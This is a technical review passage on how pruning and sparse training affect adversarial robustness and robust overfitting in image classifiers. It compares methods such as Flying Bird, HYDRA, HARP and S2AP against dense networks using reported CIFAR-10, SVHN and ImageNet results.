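Pruning can also help prove that a dense network is robust. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a rule for extending a proof from a pruned network to the original. Suppose each output score differs by at most τ between the two networks under every allowed perturbation. The correct class's score could then be τ lower in the dense network and a rival's τ higher, so the proof extends to the dense network if the correct class leads every rival by more than 2τ in the pruned one. If τ = 0.2, a proven lead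 of 0.5 is enough to show that both networks are robust, but a lead of 0.3 shows this only for the pruned network.

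## Pruning and overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training allows a direct test of whether pruning makes networks more robust by reducing overfitting. It trains a network on attacked images, so an experimenter can measure overfitting to perturbed inputs as the difference between accuracy under attack on training images and on new images.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

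min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each training step, PGD generates attacks on every image in the batch using the current weights, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the attacked images. Because the weights change, the attacks must be recomputed at every training step. With ten attack steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

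Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under PGD. Networks trained on ordinary images usually score close to zero under an attack of that strength.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

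| Dataset | Budget ε | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. With it, plain adversarial training reached 56.8% robust accuracy, matching the 56.6% published for TRADES, a newer method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test set, so their early-stopped figures are slightly optimistic.

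"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" also tested penalties on large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did, but only at certain epochs. Changing the size of the network did not stop the decline in robust accuracy late in training either, which is evidence against the idea that pruning cures overfitting by removing parameters.

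*Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robustness failing to carry over to new data as a persistent challenge. However, fitting the attacked training images closely is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can reach almost zero training loss under attack and still make few errors on new attacked images. The proof requires a suitable relation between the perturbation size and the signal strength in the data.

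### Sparse networks trained on attacked images

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether sparsity reduces robust overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and VGG-16 on the two CIFAR datasets, for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255. They used 10-step PGD for training and 20-step PGD for testing. They compared several existing pruning methods with two of their own.

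Robust Bird prunes once and keeps the mask fixed. It trains the dense network on clean images and, after each epoch, records which weights are smallest. When that list barely changes from one epoch to the next, it removes those weights, resets the others to their starting values, and begins adversarial training.

Flying Bird is a dynamic sparse training method that chooses connections the same way RigL does. It updates the mask every 2,000 steps of adversarial training. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity, pruning more if the gap between training and validation accuracy under attack keeps widening and restoring more connections if the validation loss stops changing.

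The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with sparse networks at 90% sparsity. Training accuracy is calculated by adding the reported gap to the final test accuracy.

| Network | Attacked test images, best epoch | Attacked test images, last epoch | Attacked training images, last epoch | Clean test images, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1% | 43.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Small dense, same number of weights as the sparse ones | 46.8% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
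| Random pruning | 47.1% | 45.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Magnitude pruning | 49.3% | 46.1% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Robust Bird | 49.1% | 46.6% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.9% | 49.3% | 64.4% | 82.7% |

Flying Bird+ narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 23.7 points, with 5.7 points coming from higher test accuracy and 18.0 from lower training accuracy. Robust Bird narrowed the gap by 22.2 points, about 3 of which came from higher test accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ narrowed the gap by 34.4 points, 3.8 of which came from higher test accuracy.

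A narrower gap can accompany a less robust network. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Robust Bird reduced the gap from 63.2 to 48.2 points, but final test accuracy under attack fell from 18.1% to 17.5%. The drop in this accuracy from the best epoch to the last also grew, from 4.7 to 6.0 points. Researchers still use the gap on its own as a sign of overfitting. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, equates a smaller gap with a reduction in robust overfitting.

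Even so, the rise in final test accuracy is real and depends on how much the sparse network can still memorise. At 40% sparsity, Flying Bird+ ended with 43.5% accuracy under attack, no better than the dense network. At 95% sparsity, its accuracy fell only half a point after its best epoch and ended at 48.8%. In experiments with wrong labels, He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, where light pruning left overfitting in place and heavy pruning removed it.

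WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, overfitted just as badly after losing 80% of its weights. The dense version classified 99.4% of its attacked training images correctly, and the sparse Flying Bird+ version 93.6%. Both ended with a test accuracy under attack of 46.8%, within 0.01 points of each other.

### Comparison with early stopping

Sparse training helps most when adversarial training runs for too long. On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-18 had 51.1% accuracy under attack at its best epoch, higher than any of the sparse networks had at their last. When both were stopped early, Flying Bird+ reached 51.7% at 80% sparsity and 50.9% at 90%, so it had little or no advantage over the dense network. On Tiny-ImageNet, the early-stopped dense network was half a percentage point more accurate under attack than the sparse network at 80% sparsity.

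Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity.

| Dataset and network | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dense | 47.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, dense | 23.2% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+ | 22.9% | 20.3% |

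Early stopping is simpler and gives a dense network the same robustness. However, it does not reduce the computation per epoch, while Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity needed about 91% fewer operations for the full training run. Chen and colleagues also combined Flying Bird+ with two methods that smooth training, one of which averages the weights over time, and report a further gain in robust accuracy. Pruning may therefore add to the benefit of other remedies, although it does not replace early stopping.

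Comparing pruned and dense networks at their final training epochs can make pruning look better than it is, because a dense network that has overfitted is easy to outperform. Pedley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cosentino and colleagues in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed could outperform the original under attack. A result like this is hard to interpret unless the dense network stopped at its best epoch.

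The small dense network separates the effect of size from the effect of sparse connections. It had the smallest gap in the table and lost only 1.3 points after its best epoch, so removing parameters reduces robust overfitting. But its best accuracy under attack was 4.3 points below the large dense network's. The sparse networks with the same number of weights mostly did better, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections matters as well as their number. Rice and colleagues may have seen no benefit from changing size because their networks were all large enough to overfit.

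### Why robust networks need more weights

Adversarial training usually benefits from larger networks, even though they can overfit. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A robust network has to classify a whole region around each image correctly, which can require a more complicated boundary between classes.

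Two points of class A lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and one point of class B lies at (2, 0.5). The horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3, the A points can rise to 0.3 and the B point can drop to 0.2, so that line no longer separates them. No other straight line does either, because the square of positions B can reach overlaps the strip between the two A squares. A curve that dips below B's square and rises over the A squares separates the classes, but a linear classifier cannot produce it.

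Pruning removes capacity that the network may need for such curves. Magnitude pruning also cannot take robustness into account when choosing which weights to remove, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out. Adversarial training changes the weights' values, but magnitude pruning still ranks them without measuring how their removal affects the loss under attack.

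### Learning which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, use the loss under attack to choose the weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the dense network on attacked images for 100 epochs.
2. Give each weight θᵢ an importance score sᵢ = √(6/fan-in) · θᵢ / max|θ|, where fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit and the maximum is taken over the layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train only the scores on attacked images for 20 epochs. The network computes with the top-scoring weights, but every score receives an update, so a weight can drop out and return.
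4. Keep the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and delete the others.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights on attacked images for another 100 epochs.

Suppose a layer has weights of 0.50, −0.25 and 0.10, with a fan-in of 6. The starting scores are 1, −0.5 and 0.2, so a method that keeps two weights initially keeps the same two as magnitude pruning. If training on attacked images raises the third score to 0.6, the method keeps the weight of 0.10 instead of the weight of −0.25.

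Setting the starting scores from the size of the weights was essential. With random starting scores, accuracy under attack at 90% sparsity was about 45%, no better than training a compact network from scratch. The table shows clean accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The dense network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack. The magnitude pruning in the table is the group's earlier method, which also trains and fine-tunes on attacked images.

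| Method | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grew from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. But HYDRA was less robust than the dense network at every sparsity. On ImageNet, a dense ResNet-50 scored 32.0% under attack, while HYDRA scored 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%.

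Larger networks have more spare weights, so they can be pruned further before robustness suffers. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 lost only 0.3 points of accuracy under attack. The narrower WideResNet-28-4 lost 2.0 points according to Sehwag and colleagues' table, or 1.4 according to their text.

These networks also had less overfitting for pruning to reduce. Chen and colleagues note that HYDRA's CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels. In Rice and colleagues' tests, additional data was the only remedy for overfitting that sometimes worked better than early stopping.

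In one case, on SVHN, a WideResNet-28-4 pruned to 90% sparsity with HYDRA did beat its dense parent. Accuracy under attack was 62.8%, up from 60.1%, and clean accuracy was 94.4%, up from 93.5%. Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign that the dense network had room to generalise better. The pruned network had trained for about 120 more epochs than its parent, which could have raised or lowered its accuracy.

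Choosing which weights to keep by minimising the adversarial loss can have a much larger effect than regularisation. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images, which had 0% accuracy under attack, and searched for the half of its weights that performed best under attack. Without fine-tuning, that half reached 43.5% accuracy under attack. The search in effect trains the network by deleting weights instead of adjusting them.

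### Pruned and dense networks under one protocol

Researchers have tested adversarial pruning methods with different attacks, training recipes and sparsities, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Adversarial pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 26 methods and re-tested the 11 with usable code. They pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked every network with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

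Their benchmark ranks pruning methods and also lists the unpruned parent networks for five methods that prune after training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HARP learns how many weights to remove from each layer and which ones. R-ADMM pulls the weights towards a sparse solution while training on attacked images. MAD estimates how much each weight matters under attack, and PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate its unpruned parent.

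| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| R-ADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10, across both architectures, removing individual weights lowered robustness in 29 of 30 comparisons with the original dense network. The exception was HYDRA on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, which gained one point. On SVHN, the pruned network was more robust in 6 of 23 comparisons, by up to 3.9 points, but one of those six had lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Piras and colleagues had trouble getting several methods to work on SVHN, so they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

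Flying Bird had the highest robust accuracy at 90% sparsity on ResNet-18 (46.5%). Its network is sparse from the start, so there is no dense parent to compare it with. A fair comparison would need a dense network trained with the same recipe.

The best methods in the benchmark remove different shares of weights from different layers. This also helps plain magnitude pruning. At 99% sparsity on ResNet-18, magnitude pruning scored 30.0% under AutoAttack when every layer lost the same share, and 37.0% when a simple rule called LAMP set the shares. With LAMP, it scored higher than MAD and PwoA, which are much more complicated methods.

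Piras and colleagues also found that earlier papers had overestimated robustness by relying on PGD, reporting figures up to 6.4 points higher than AutoAttack gave at similar sparsities. Some of that difference would appear for dense networks too. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the early-stopped dense network's accuracy by 3.7 points and the sparse networks' by 4.1 to 4.6. PGD, the weaker attack, therefore overstated the robustness of the sparse networks slightly more.

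The ranking of methods also depends on the size of the perturbation. HARP was the most robust under small perturbations, HYDRA under large ones, and Flying Bird mostly within a narrow range around 8/255, the budget researchers normally use.

### Making the choice of weights more stable

A small change in the scores can change which weights HYDRA or HARP keeps. If two weights compete for the last place with scores of 0.501 and 0.500, a shift of 0.002 swaps them. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, look for scores that give a low loss under attack even after the worst small shift z:

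min over s of max over z of L(w ⊙ M(s + z, k)), with ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖s‖ in each layer

M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest scores, L is the loss on attacked images, and γ is between 0.001 and 0.0075. The method applies sharpness-aware minimisation, which SAFE uses on weights, to the scores. It then fine-tunes the surviving weights with a similar search over small changes to those weights.

Piras and colleagues report gains of up to 2 percentage points from adding S2AP to HARP and HYDRA. The largest gain in their main CIFAR-10 table is 1.3 points. Results for the dense networks are in an appendix. The following accuracies under AutoAttack combine both sets of results, with HARP as the pruning method.

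| Network and dataset | Dense | HARP, 90% sparse | HARP with S2AP, 90% sparse | HARP with S2AP, 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 49.5% | 50.3% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 45.1% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 50.5% | 51.8% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 36.8% | 24.1% | 25.6% | 15.8% |

On CIFAR-10, networks pruned to 90% sparsity with S2AP beat their dense parents by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The dense parents did not receive the extra epochs or the sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which can also improve dense networks, so the gains may not come from sparsity. On ImageNet, pruning to the same sparsity lost 11 points even with S2AP.

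The comparison between pruned and dense networks also depends on the training recipe. In the S2AP experiments, HARP at 90% sparsity matched the robustness of its dense parent, but in the benchmark it fell 4 points short of an almost equally robust parent. The S2AP experiments used TRADES to train the networks both before and after pruning. At 90% sparsity, their clean accuracy was lower than in the benchmark (81.6% against 83.4%), so part of the difference may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

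Piras and colleagues also report a "robust generalization gap" for S2AP, but they define it as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, both on test images. This difference measures how much accuracy drops under attack, so it doesn't show whether S2AP reduces overfitting.
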